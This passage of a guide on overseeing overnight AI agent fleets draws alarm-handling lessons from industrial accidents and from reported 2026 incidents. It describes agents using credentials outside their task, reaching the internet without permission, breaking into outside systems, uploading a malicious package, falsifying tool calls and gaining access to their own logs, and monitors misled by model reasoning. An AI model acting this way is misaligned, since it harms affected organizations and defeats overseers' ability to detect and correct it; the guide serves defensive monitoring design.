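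| 6:35 a.m. | The shift lead phoned the supervisor on call, who agreed to another attempt |
| 7:20 a.m. | The staff restarted the line again and pumped for about half an hour |
| 10:16 a.m. | A regional manager saw no need to send anyone to look and was content with a third restart |
| 11:17 a.m. | A gas company worker phoned to report oil in a creek |

Enbridge began closing valves within a minute or so of that call. By then about 843,000 gallons of crude oil had escaped. The cleanup had cost $767 million by October 2011, and about 320 people reported symptoms consistent with exposure to the oil.

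The staff's explanation was wrong but understandable. One analyst told NTSB that column separation accounted for three of every five calls in a typical shift. Few of the operators had ever seen a real rupture, and the simulator they used to practice for leaks did not include this leak alarm. But the land around Marshall is almost flat, which makes column separation unlikely, and the records showed that leak alarms were rare on this line. The procedures did not ensure that staff ruled out a leak before accepting a less serious cause.

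An overseer should check the most dangerous plausible explanation first. If an agent has used an unfamiliar key, for example, the overseer should look up what the key opens before assuming that it opens only a test system. The lookup takes a minute, and the assumption could be wrong.

The regional manager reasoned, "We haven't had any phone calls." Residents had been phoning the local emergency line about the smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but nobody had told Enbridge. A lack of complaints is even weaker evidence about an agent at 3 a.m., when customers are asleep.

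During the Marshall rupture, nobody in Edmonton asked anyone near the site to check. The fourth edition of the EEMUA guide includes the rupture in its accident summaries and has a section on unoccupied and remote control rooms that covers the role of field staff in handling alarms. An agent team has no field staff, but it can check the affected system directly. For example, a database's log is better evidence of what an agent deleted than the agent's summary.

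### Authority to stop and to restart

Enbridge's operators had the authority to stop the line. The night operator nearly identified the leak during the first restart, when he told a colleague that the line might be drained "or else I'm leaking". But he, the shift lead and the supervisor on call all deferred to the analyst, who was outside the chain of command and had called the alarm false. The NTSB compares this with two earlier accidents, a collision on an airport runway and a ship's grounding, in which the person in charge handed over to a subordinate who seemed to know more.

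Overseers need more than permission to stop an agent. The escalation path should name one person to make that decision, with advice from specialists. Someone on the call should also be assigned to argue for the worst explanation.

Enbridge also required staff to shut the line down if they could not explain an abnormal reading within ten minutes, a rule that should have prevented most of the damage. The company adopted it after a 1991 spill in Minnesota, where operators had also blamed column separation and kept pumping for more than an hour. By 2010, staff were used to exceeding the limit, and during the first restart the shift lead used an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. Canada's National Energy Board also found that Enbridge had not followed approved procedures.

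The two restarts accounted for 81 percent of the oil spilled. If staff had stopped the first after ten minutes and sent somebody to look, they would have pumped roughly 75,000 gallons, at the restarts' average rate, instead of 683,000. The NTSB already knew the cause when it judged the staff's decisions, which makes the signs look clearer than they were that night. A fixed time limit would still have worked, because it doesn't depend on anyone having the right diagnosis. Software should enforce such a limit for agents, because tired people tend to give themselves a few more minutes.

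Restarting a run should be harder than stopping it. Enbridge's procedures let staff restart the line without further approval if an alarm was "false", so one person's judgment could remove the need for a second opinion. The hypothetical team could let anyone on the escalation path stop a run alone but require two people to lift a hold after a high-priority alarm. At night, this usually means leaving the hold in place until morning.

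### Handing over between shifts

Enbridge's outgoing shift passed on information by word of mouth, and the company did not require a written record. The incoming shift lead told the NTSB that nobody had mentioned the leak alarm or the shutdown to him. The incoming operator knew about the planned restart but not the alarms. In the morning, the third shift heard that the problem was column separation. One of its operators checked the earlier pressure data, noticed the large drop at Marshall and told his shift lead. The shift lead's colleague then phoned the regional manager.

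A handover should therefore separate what people observed from what they think caused it. "Pressure at Marshall has been zero since 5:58 p.m.; we think it is column separation, but nobody has checked" would have prompted questions. The hypothetical team's overseer can leave the reviewers a similar note each morning, listing the open alarms, the remaining holds, the evidence and any unconfirmed explanations.

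The International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide* has a checklist for crews about to leave an engine room unattended. They confirm that no alarms are active or switched off without the chief engineer's approval, that the fire detectors work and that the bridge knows the room will be unattended. At the evening handover, before the 500 runs start, a reviewer could check for open alarms and disabled detectors, and make sure that the overseer and the backup both know they are on call. If nobody confirms this, the riskiest runs should not start.

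### What the message should contain

A woken person may never have seen the run before and will probably read the first message on a phone. Here is a poor message about an agent that used someone else's credential:

> CRITICAL: Policy violation detected in run 317. Please investigate.

The alarm message gives the overseer nothing to decide. They have to find the run, read up to 200 tool calls and work out which policy it broke, whether the agent is still working and how much time is left. A better message answers those questions in that order.

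| What the overseer needs | Message |
|---|---|
| The event | Run 317 used a database key that its task did not include. |
| What the agent was asked to do | Build the weekly sales report from the reporting database. |
| What it did | It got an access error at 2:04, found the key in a configuration file and read about 1,200 customer records. The database log shows no changes. |
| What is on hold | The run stopped at 2:10, and the software has confirmed this. The key still works. |
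| Time left | Resolve this by 3:10. If nobody has acknowledged by 2:50, the software will revoke the key and stop the runs that could use it. |
| Choice 1: revoke the key | No copy of the key will work, but invoicing will stop until somebody issues a new one. |
| Choice 2: keep the key until morning | Invoicing will continue, but anyone with a copy of the key can still use it. |
| Choice 3: stop all runs | This protects against other runs using the key, but loses the night's work. The log shows no other run using it so far. |

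The event comes first in the message because a phone may show only one line. The message should leave out customers' details and the key itself, since other people may see the screen. The page also needs its own ringtone, unlike the alarms in Enbridge's control system, which all used the same sound however urgent they were.

Software should take the facts in the message from system logs, not from the agent's own account. If the message suggests a cause, it should label the cause as unconfirmed and include any evidence against it. At Marshall, "column separation" would have been harder to accept as an explanation if the message had also listed "flat ground, zero pressure, most of the oil missing".

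The team can easily test its messages by showing old ones to a colleague who doesn't know the runs and timing how long the colleague takes to choose an action and explain its effects. If that takes more than a few minutes, or the colleague has to open the transcript to find a basic fact, the message needs more work.

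## Handling many alarms at once

The message about run 317 was written for an overseer who has only one alarm to read. A fault in something that many runs share can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, and 300 alarms at 30 minutes each would take 150 hours to handle. The software has to use rules the team wrote beforehand to combine these alarms before they reach anyone.

### What counts as a flood

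An alarm flood is a period in which alarms arrive faster than a person can handle them. In control rooms, a flood usually starts when an operator gets more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes. The gap between the two thresholds works like a deadband, so if the rate moves between eight and twelve, the plant records one long flood instead of several short ones.

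*Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board, compares industry guidance on alarm floods. The ASM Consortium holds that people can analyze and react to at most about ten alarms in ten minutes. EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset as "hard to cope with", and states that above 100 the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system.

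For an overseer on call, who needs about 30 minutes for each page, a second page within that half hour already arrives too fast.

### Why one fault sets off many alarms

*Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton, Harrison and colleagues) cites earlier work that blames floods of alarms on designers' habit of giving each measurement its own indication, with limits that suit normal operation. When a pump stops, the flow, pressure, temperature and level downstream may all leave their normal ranges. Each alarm is correct, but they all come from one event. A nuclear power station can produce 50 to 300 alarms a minute in a major incident.

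An agent fleet multiplies alarms in a similar way:

alarms = runs affected × alarms per fault in each run × repeats

Suppose a shared fault affects 300 runs. Each run reports it in four ways, as in the earlier example of the expired credential, and each retries 40 times:

300 × 4 × 40 = 48,000 alarms

Rationalization can reduce the four alarms to one, and merging a single agent's repeated alarms can reduce the 40 to one. Both methods work on one run at a time, so 300 alarms still remain. To reduce those, the software has to compare runs with each other.

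### Milford Haven, 1994

On July 24, 1994, an electrical storm upset several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. The refinery supplied the Pembroke Cracking Company, where staff shut down every unit except the catalytic cracker during the morning. About five hours after the trouble began, roughly 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded.

According to HSE, pumps were filling a vessel whose outlet valve was shut, although the control system showed the valve as open. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, a pipe that carries waste gas away for burning. The flare system could not handle that much liquid, and an outlet pipe broke.

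In its full investigation report, published in 1997, HSE counted 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, or one every 2.4 seconds, for two operators to deal with. About 87 percent of the alarms set up in the control system were high priority. If the alarms that sounded had the same mix, about 240 of the 275 were high priority, so the ranking hardly helped the operators choose which to deal with first. If only the recommended 5 percent had been high priority, there would have been about 14.

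Giving fewer alarms high priority would have made the important ones easier to find, but a better display might have helped more. HSE criticized the control panel's graphics for giving no overview of the process. A screen that compared the flow into the vessel with the flow out would have shown that the vessel was filling up, whatever the valve's indicator showed. HSE also found poor maintenance and a plant modification that nobody had assessed, so better alarms and displays alone might not have prevented the accident.

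### The Toledo refinery, 2022

The alarm flood at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, lasted most of a day. Shortly after 7 a.m. on September 20, 2022, a pipe broke and leaked naphtha, a flammable liquid similar to gasoline. Staff shut down one unit but kept the main crude oil tower running, and it was unstable for much of the day.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4:56 p.m. | The night shift removed all light crude oil from the tower's feed, which upset the tower again |
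| 5:41 p.m. | With a drum of naphtha filling quickly, an operator opened a valve to send the excess to a second tower |
| 6:10 p.m. | The second tower had overflowed into the refinery's fuel gas drum, and a high-level alarm sounded there |
| 6:17 p.m. | An operator radioed the workers outside to check the drum |
| 6:46 p.m. | Two workers, who were brothers, had opened the drum to drain it. The naphtha vapor caught fire and killed them both |
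| 7:04 p.m. | Somebody closed the valve that had been feeding the overflow |

The CSB counted 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of 52 every ten minutes. On the night shift, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 every ten minutes. The console received 55 alarms in the seven minutes before the radio call. The drum's alarm had high priority and its own color, but this didn't help much because the operators were too busy.

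One operator normally ran this console. That night there were two, one who had been working it alone for less than a month and another with six years' experience who had come in to help. If they shared the alarms equally, each got 12 in the quietest ten minutes and about 140 in the busiest, so both were in a flood throughout.

Only two ten-minute periods before the fire had fewer than ten alarms, one with five that morning and one with three that afternoon. Under the usual rule, only the afternoon period had few enough alarms to end a flood, so the operators faced one flood of more than nine hours, a ten-minute break, and another flood of more than two hours.

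Many of the alarms were repeats. In the 75 minutes before the fire, 203 sources produced 765 alarms, and six of those sources accounted for 47 percent. CSB writes that deadbands and delays could have reduced the repeats. They would not have ended the flood, because the other 197 sources produced about 400 alarms in the same period.

| Treatment | Alarms | Per ten minutes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 765 | 102 |
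| The six busiest sources sound once each | about 410 | 55 |
| Every source sounds once | 203 | 27 |

The most frequent alarm, for high flow into the fuel gas drum, sounded 22 times in one minute. It might have helped the operators work out where the liquid was coming from, but CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it. An operator had also temporarily hidden the two high-level alarms on the second tower while it was filling. This took two useful signs off the screen, though a person can have a good reason to hide an alarm they already know about.

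The best chance to prevent the accident came three years earlier, in 2019, when the fuel gas drum overfilled in the same way. The refinery did not add any engineering control afterwards to prevent a repeat. An automatic cut-off for the naphtha would not have depended on anyone reading an alarm.

The refinery also had no guidance on which abnormal conditions required staff to shut down the crude tower. CSB judged that a shutdown would probably have let them cope with the alarms and find the open valve. By the evening, the staff had spent almost 12 hours trying to stabilize the tower. With a written limit, they might have shut it down much earlier.

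### The San Francisco blackout, 2025

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off many of its traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it's safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the delayed replies added to the congestion. Waymo eventually paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

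These were approval requests, not alarms, and nothing was wrong with the cars. They still overloaded the people who had to answer them. Waymo did not publish the number of requests or the length of the delays, but invented figures show how such a backlog grows. Suppose 70 assistants each take 30 seconds per request, so together they answer 140 a minute. If 200 requests a minute arrive for 20 minutes:

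backlog = (200 − 140) × 20 = 1,200 requests

A car that requests help at that point waits almost nine minutes. If the rate then drops to 100 requests a minute, the assistants reduce the backlog by only 40 a minute, so delays continue for another half hour after the spike. If the cars had sent 30 percent fewer requests during the spike, the assistants would have kept up.

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and found that they worked in smaller outages. Its remedy is to tell the whole fleet about power cuts so that the cars can cross dark junctions with less help. The spike would probably have been smaller if the cars had had that information on the day. The change also removes some protection, because a person checking a particular junction can catch a hazard that a general message about a power cut doesn't cover.

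A team that uses agents should look for requests that many runs could send at once. If 40 runs request permission to continue without the issue tracker, one person should answer once for all 40. The software should apply that answer only to this outage and only to runs that sent the same request.

### Which remedies to use first

A team has five main remedies for a flood. It should normally use them in the order below, because the early ones keep all the information and the later ones lose information or work.

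**The software groups alarms by common cause.** It looks for alarms that arrive close together and share a tool, credential, model version or error message, and shows them as one item with a count and a list of the runs. To recognize alarms that look different from the failure that caused them, it also needs a record of what each run depends on. The team can generate this record from the stored prompts and connectors before the overnight runs start.

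Grouping too broadly is dangerous, so a group should include only alarms that its supposed cause would produce. A failed file store would explain "Could not save the report" but not "deleted 400 records", even if the second alarm arrives in the same minute and from one of the same runs.

**Showing the first alarm.** The earliest alarm in a group is often the closest to the cause, so it should stay at the top while later ones add to the count. But it can also come from an effect of the problem. If a monitor tests the file store every five minutes, the first alarm may come from a run that needed the store, and the alarm about the store itself may arrive four minutes later. Each new group needs its own first alarm. At Toledo, the first alarm of the day would have pointed to the morning's problem, not to the valve somebody opened at 5:41 p.m.

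**Designers can suppress alarms that a known state makes meaningless.** The National Institutes of Health describes flood suppression as temporarily removing the alarms that people expect after a unit trips, so that only the most relevant remain. ISA-18.2 includes two related methods. State-based alarming changes an alarm's settings to suit the state of the equipment, so that an idle pump doesn't trigger a low-flow alarm. Logical suppression uses one alarm to silence others that add no information. An agent team could suppress alarms in the same way during planned database maintenance or after a tool has failed.

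Before suppressing alarms based on a state, the software has to confirm that state with a direct test. At Milford Haven, a rule that relied on the valve's indicated position would have suppressed the wrong alarms. Suppression also needs a short expiry. At Toledo, operators could hide some alarms for up to 12 hours, a full shift, so an alarm hidden at midday could stay hidden from the next shift. For a failed tool, the software could suppress alarms for ten minutes at a time and renew the suppression only if a new test also fails.

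**Each source of alarms should have its own rate cap**, so that one noisy tool can't use up the limit for everything else. A cap limits how often one run, rule or tool can alert anyone, and turns the rest into a count. It works even when nobody has foreseen the cause, but it limits useful alarms as well as useless ones. Toledo's most frequent alarm would have been an obvious one to cap, but it was also one of the best clues. The display should therefore show that the alarm has sounded 22 times in a minute, because the rate can help explain what is wrong. Someone can also set off a flood of alarms deliberately to hide another action, so the most serious alarms should be exempt from any cap.

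Pausing the agents stops the flood of alarms but loses work. The team can start with milder measures, such as pausing retries and not starting new runs, and stop runs already under way only if necessary.

The software should do this on its own when runs start failing together. If 5 percent of the hypothetical team's 500 runs fail on an ordinary night, that is 25 failures in eight hours, or about one every 20 minutes. If the failures are independent, the chance of five or more in a given ten-minute period is about 0.02 percent. So when five runs fail within ten minutes, the software can pause new runs until it has tested the tools that the failed runs share. This would cause a needless pause on roughly one night in a hundred, which does little harm.

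If many agents are changing live systems and nobody knows why they are going wrong, the software should pause them first and sort the alarms afterwards. Staff at both Milford Haven and Toledo kept a unit running through the upset instead of stopping it.

### A shared tool fails at 2 a.m.

Suppose the hypothetical team's shared file store fails at 2 a.m. and stops 300 of the 500 runs. If every stopped run paged the overseer, the phone would ring 300 times. Just acknowledging the pages, at ten seconds each, would take 50 minutes. The pages would also escalate and wake the backup and the manager.

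The runs report the failure in different ways. In 240 of them, the error message names the file store. Another 45 are waiting for a file that one of those 240 should have produced. The last 15 time out with no reason given.

| Step | Runs it covers | Pages left |
|---|---|---|
| No grouping | None | 300 |
| Group errors that name the file store | 240 | 61 |
| Add runs that are waiting for one of those 240 | 45 | 16 |
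| Add time-outs in runs that use the file store | 15 | 1 |

The last step relies on the weakest evidence, because a run can use the file store and time out for another reason. The software should mark those 15 as probable and check them again when the store recovers. Any that still time out become a separate item.

Grouping doesn't settle whether the remaining page is necessary. Under the team's rules, a stopped run normally waits for the review queue. If none of the 300 has to finish before morning, the overseer can stay asleep and the reviewers get a single item. But suppose one of them prepares the payroll file that is due at 6 a.m. By the earlier calculation, the latest time to page is 4:20. That calculation allowed only ten minutes to stop a harmful run, and repairing a file store may take much longer. The software therefore spends ten minutes testing the store and then sends one page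 at 2:10:

> The shared file store has refused every request since 2:00. 300 runs have stopped and retries are paused. The one urgent run is payroll, due at 6:00. You can switch to the backup store or call the storage team.

If the retries aren't paused, 300 runs that each retry every three minutes would send the store 100 requests a minute, which could slow its recovery. One small test each minute gives the same information. When the store works again, the software should first restart five runs, including payroll. If they succeed, it can restart the other 295 in batches of 50, one every ten minutes, so the last batch starts about an hour after the first five runs. Similarly, during the blackout Waymo had its cars park so that it could return them to their depots in waves.

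An outage also makes some dangerous behavior more likely. The agent that searched configuration files for other keys did so after an access error, and this fault gives 300 agents such an error at once. If one in a hundred did the same, a rule that suppressed every alarm from the affected runs would hide three searches for keys. The software should suppress only the messages that the outage explains, so an agent that has used a key outside its task still triggers a page. A run that stopped partway through a change to a live system also needs its own alarm. The night could then end with two pages, which is still within the team's ceiling.

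Reading all 300 runs separately would take the reviewers 60 hours. In the morning, they can instead treat the outage as one item, confirm the cause, and open only the runs that did not finish properly after the restart.

### Whether reducing alarms removes useful information

Stanton and colleagues doubt that alarm reduction helps as much as engineers expect. They argue that seemingly redundant alarms can help operators follow a disturbance as it develops, and that without them operators have to search for the same information elsewhere. In a 1989 experiment they cite, an advanced display cut the number of alarms by 80 percent, but operators made more control actions and took longer to bring the plant under control. Another study of a logical suppression system found no improvement in performance.

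Alarm reduction usually changes both how fast messages arrive and what share of them matter. Their own experiment varied the two separately. They divided 45 people into nine groups and asked them to pick out target alarms from a scrolling list while doing a second task. Messages arrived every one, four or eight seconds, and 2, 6 or 10 percent of them were targets. Detection was worse at one message a second than at the two slower speeds, and did not differ between those two. The share of targets made no significant difference.

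This result does not necessarily contradict the evidence that people stop responding when most alarms are false, because the participants had to classify every message, whereas clinicians and overseers can ignore them all. The highest share was also only 10 percent, and with five people in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. The result suggests that removing a few useless messages from a slow list won't help people find the important ones. The study did not test whether people will get up at night for a pager that is usually wrong.

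The 1989 experiment is also hard to interpret. The advanced display colored the alarms as well as removing some, so either change could explain the extra work, and the researchers thought the additional actions might reflect better diagnosis. The objection still has some merit, because reducing the number of alarms is only a means to an end. Stanton and colleagues suggest judging a system by measures such as how long operators take to reach a diagnosis and whether their actions succeed, and a team can measure both in a drill.

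The usual reply is that suppressed alarms can stay visible on request. If the page at 2:10 opens a list of all 300 runs, with their original messages and times, the overseer loses only the ringing. This answers much of the objection for someone who was asleep and wasn't following events. It's less convincing for someone at a console, who may have been using the stream of alarms to follow what was happening.

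The reply also holds only if people know when to look, and someone who doesn't know an alarm exists won't ask to see it. At Toledo, hiding the tower's level alarms removed them from the screens the operators were watching. The group's summary should therefore show how many alarms it contains and of what kinds, and highlight anything new. For example, "300 stopped runs, 2 with a different error since 2:25" gives the overseer a reason to open the list.

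Stanton and colleagues would put more effort into defining alarms well and presenting them better, and less into blocking alarms that have already gone off. They particularly dislike scrolling lists, where new messages push older ones off the screen. Many agent teams send their alarms to a chat channel, which has the same fault. A page with one line for each shared tool, showing how many runs it has stopped, would let an overseer quickly see whether the trouble has one source or several.

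### Targets for a single flood

ISA-18.2's target of less than 1 percent of the time in flood is measured over at least 30 days of data. CSB points out that 1 percent of a month is about 7.2 hours. A plant could have a single seven-hour flood, all on one operator's shift, and still meet the target.

The target is even less useful for agents. If the hypothetical team's 300 pages all arrived within ten minutes, the team would be in flood for only about 0.02 percent of the month. It should also record the largest number of alarms in any ten minutes, which would make such a night obvious in its routine reports.

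In June 2024, CSB recommended that ISA add targets to ISA-18.2 for the number of alarm floods, the length of each, the number of alarms in each and the peak alarm rate. The standard already tells plants to analyze all four. At a minimum, CSB wants a limit on the peak rate, above which a plant would have to improve its alarms.

ISA has agreed to the change but has not yet published it. According to CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA supplied a plan and a timetable, and in May 2025 CSB classified the recommendation as open with an acceptable response. ISA's committee had already begun revising the standard when CSB made its request, but ISA's standards news listed no new edition in June 2026.

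The CSB cannot enforce its recommendations, and it may be closed before it can follow up on this one. Insurance Journal's *Trump Admin Wants to Close Watchdog on West Virginia's Chemical Disasters* (2026) reported in June that the administration wanted to close the agency.

The refinery moved faster. CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* for the site's new owner, the Ohio Refining Company, records that the company now measures floods every day as well as every month. Whenever a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes, a team reviews the case and decides what to change. The company also rationalized its alarms, which significantly improved the console that had been in flood on the day of the fire. CSB closed that recommendation in December 2024. An agent team can also review every flood the next day, without waiting for ISA, and ask which alarms with a shared cause the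 software failed to group.

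## Finding failures that raise no alarm

The hypothetical team wants most nights to pass without a page, so a night when the alarm system is broken can look just like a good one. A night without a page has four common explanations.

| Explanation | Example | How the team could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agents are fine | All 500 runs did their work properly | Audit a random sample, which supports this explanation but can't prove it |
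| The detector missed a fault | An agent left half the customers out of a report | Audit quiet runs and plant known faults |
| The alarm did not arrive | The phone network dropped the message | Send test messages through the same channel |
| The run never started | The scheduler's credential expired at midnight | Compare the runs that started with a list of those expected |

A long silence can itself be a warning, but only for a team that normally gets many alarms. At 0.7 pages a night, the chance of a week without pages is 0.7 percent. Suppose there is also a 1 percent chance that the alarm system broke a week ago. After a silent week:

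chance that it is broken = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0074) = 58%

A team that averages 0.1 pages a night would have a week with no pages about half the time, so it can't learn much from waiting.

### Three alarm systems that failed silently

On August 14, 2003, a blackout in the northeastern United States and Ontario cut off power to about 50 million people. A US-Canadian task force found that the control room alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had stalled at 2:14 p.m. The control system still collected valid data, but no new alarms appeared, and for more than an hour the operators did not realize that anything was wrong with their computers.

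At 2:32 a neighboring utility phoned FirstEnergy about a line that had briefly tripped. FirstEnergy had no alarm or log entry for it, which should have raised doubts about the alarm system. The server running the alarm software failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the stalled software and failed 13 minutes later. Both failures automatically paged the computer staff, who restarted the system but did not check with the operators that alarms were working again. The alarms were still down when three major lines failed between 3:05 and 3:41. The automatic pages reported server failures, but nothing checked whether an alarm could still reach an operator.

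GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, had an alarm for failed backups, but nobody received it. On January 31, 2017, an engineer deleted most of the main database by mistake, and the place where the daily backups should have been was empty. According to GitLab's review, the backups had been failing because the backup program was written for an older version of the database. Each failure triggered an email, but the receiving mail server rejected it because it lacked the required authentication. GitLab recovered most of its data from a copy that an engineer had made six hours earlier for another purpose.

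Emailing an alert about each failure works only if the emails arrive. A separate daily check for a recent backup of a plausible size would have found the problem without those emails, and a trial restoration would have been better still.

On January 22, 2018, gas entered the Pryor Trust gas well in Oklahoma, and the blowout and fire that followed killed five workers. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) found that both the day and night drillers had turned off the entire alarm system, which contributed to their missing signs of the gas. The alarms did not adapt to different stages of the work, and CSB concluded that, had they been on, they would have sounded excessively during the 14 hours before the blowout.

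An overseer who mutes a chat channel or silences a phone is doing much the same thing as suppressing an alarm, so muting should also expire, and a muted alarm should appear on the evening handover list. The team also needs to fix whatever made people mute it, or they will mute it again.

### How people learned of the 2026 agent incidents

OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning did not cover the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in, but people at the company had received other signals, some weeks earlier. The timeline below combines OpenAI's account with Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models.

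| Date | Signal | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not know about the message board |
| June 27 | A security tool reported suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using a message board | On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop |
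| July 4 | Heavy agent activity caused an outage in a shared internal service | Staff opened a security investigation the next day, rebuilt the service and allowed experiments to restart on July 7 |
| July 13 | Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access | OpenAI did not yet know that the intruders were its own agents |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | OpenAI made the connection four days later |
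| July 19 | A security alert reported unusual use of credentials | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the runs |

The software developer Simon Willison writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) that OpenAI discovered its part in the attack when it asked for credentials to be revoked and learned that they had already been revoked.

The signals in May and June did reach people, so better detectors alone would not have been enough. Each signal may have looked minor to those who saw it, and the July 4 outage could have looked like an ordinary reliability problem. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board before the people in charge understood its significance. The hypothetical team should keep one list of unexplained events, including outages, and read the earlier entries whenever it adds a new one. It should also save a copy of the evidence before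 repairing anything.

For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. This rule would have stopped the evaluation in June only if OpenAI had ranked the alert as most severe. Software should apply the pause, since staff can get used to ignoring such a rule, as they did at Enbridge.

Anthropic learned of security incidents involving its models because OpenAI had announced its own. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review that began on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. By the next day, staff had found three cases in which Claude models had entered real organizations' systems during tests. The earliest case known at that point dated from April. Two of the three organizations had noticed nothing before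 Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic could not at first reach the third.

One of the models had also uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The repository's security system removed it after about an hour, but Anthropic did not find out until its review. An outside service can stop an agent's harmful action without the agent's owner hearing about it. The team should treat a suspended account, a revoked key or a removed file as a possible sign of trouble with an agent, and make sure that such notices go to an inbox somebody reads.

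The first review missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had used an AI agent to search for transcripts of tests that might have had internet access, but it missed some. Staff found the gap in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude's review found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

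A search can find faults only in the records it includes. Before relying on one, the hypothetical team should compare the number of transcripts with the number of runs in a separate record, such as the cloud provider's bill.

### Heartbeats

A heartbeat is a regular signal that a system is working, and its absence raises an alarm. GitLab's backup system did the reverse and sent an email only when a backup failed, so a rejected email looked the same to the staff as a successful backup. Software has to check for the heartbeat, because people rarely notice when a routine "all well" message doesn't come.

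The team needs heartbeats from four places.

| Source | What the heartbeat should confirm | First response if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduler | Every expected run has started | Start the missing runs |
| Each agent | The work has moved forward since the last heartbeat | Pause the run and put it in the review queue |
| Detector | It has just flagged a harmless test action | Block actions that need checking and restart the detector |
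| Paging channel | A test message has reached the overseer's phone | Use the second channel |

A heartbeat can get lost in transit even when its sender is healthy. Suppose each run lasts 50 minutes and sends a heartbeat every five minutes, and the fleet sends 5,000 a night. If 1 percent get lost at random, the number of false alarms depends heavily on how many missed heartbeats the team requires before raising an alarm.

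| Missed heartbeats in a row | False alarms a night | Time to notice a real failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | Up to 5 minutes |
| 2 | about 0.5 | 5 to 10 minutes |
| 3 | about 0.004 | 10 to 15 minutes |

Waiting for three is reasonable for an ordinary run. A detector that guards irreversible actions needs a faster check, or the actions have to wait until the detector confirms that it is working.

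The heartbeat also has to depend on useful work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague where some code was. It asked the wrong person, then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A heartbeat that confirmed only that the program was running would have continued throughout, while one that required a new file, a completed step or an answered message would have stopped after a few minutes.

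A message that a run has finished isn't enough to show that it succeeded. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 failed runs from one public collection, a content filter had ended the run with an error, but the surrounding software still returned a final answer that no agent had written. The team should record how a run ended separately from whether it produced any output.

Something must also monitor the program that checks the heartbeats. That program can send a signal every few minutes to a simple service from another company, which phones the overseer if the signals stop. The overseer's phone still has to work, so the daytime reviewers should send a test page before each night.

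### Monitors that do not share the agents' faults

FirstEnergy's backup server did not help because it took over the same stalled software. A monitor for agents can have the same weakness if it shares their model, host or credentials. An outage at the model's provider would then stop both the agents and their monitor, and an expired credential could too.

When a reviewer and an agent run on the same model, they can also make the same errors of judgment. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, so they had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5 percent of the agents in the attack ran on that same model. METR found that the model's analyses often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and the analysis did not make clear that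 this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

The records had similar problems. Agents had falsified tool calls in about 7 percent of the transcripts, apparently as small experiments. By July 19, agents also had administrator access to the system that stored their messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they altered the messages but can't rule it out. An agent should therefore never be able to edit the logs that people would use to investigate it.

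A model's written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read this reasoning after a run, they caught the other incidents but missed the case of the uploaded package, because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Separate monitors that block actions during a run caught such behavior reliably. In July, Anthropic's staff had also relied too much on what the models wrote about their beliefs, and the company later said it should not have made such strong claims on that basis.

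For the hypothetical team, an independent monitor would run in a separate cloud account with its own read-only credentials and use a model from another company. It would get its facts from database and network logs. Two models can still miss the same failures, since developers train them on similar material. If each missed 17 percent of dangerous actions independently, about 3 percent would get past both, but if they always missed the same ones, the second model would catch nothing extra. The team can estimate how much their misses overlap by testing both models on the same planted faults.

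### Planted tests

Airports test baggage screeners by adding pictures of weapons or bombs to X-ray images of real bags. The software, called threat image projection, then tells the screener whether they found the planted item. This lets the airport measure how well each screener detects threats that they would otherwise almost never see. Becker and colleagues found that realistic planted targets also help people notice real ones.

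A projected image tests only the person at the X-ray screen, while undercover testers carrying fake weapons test the whole checkpoint. In 2015, ABC News reported that testers had got mock explosives or weapons past US airport screening in 67 of 70 attempts.

An agent team likewise needs to test both the parts and the whole. It could plant a few harmless faults each night, such as an attempt to delete an empty decoy table, and check that the detector flags them. These tests can stop before they reach anyone's phone. One test a week should run during the day and page the overseer. A monthly page at night would test whether the overseer wakes up and can use the stop control, but it also interrupts their sleep.

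Monthly tests provide little evidence of how reliably the overseer answers pages. An overseer who answered all 12 in a year could still have a true miss rate as high as 22 percent, so the tests could not rule out the 20 percent the team assumed for its escalation path. Daytime tests can check the phone and the paging company much more often, but they can't check whether the overseer sleeps through a call.

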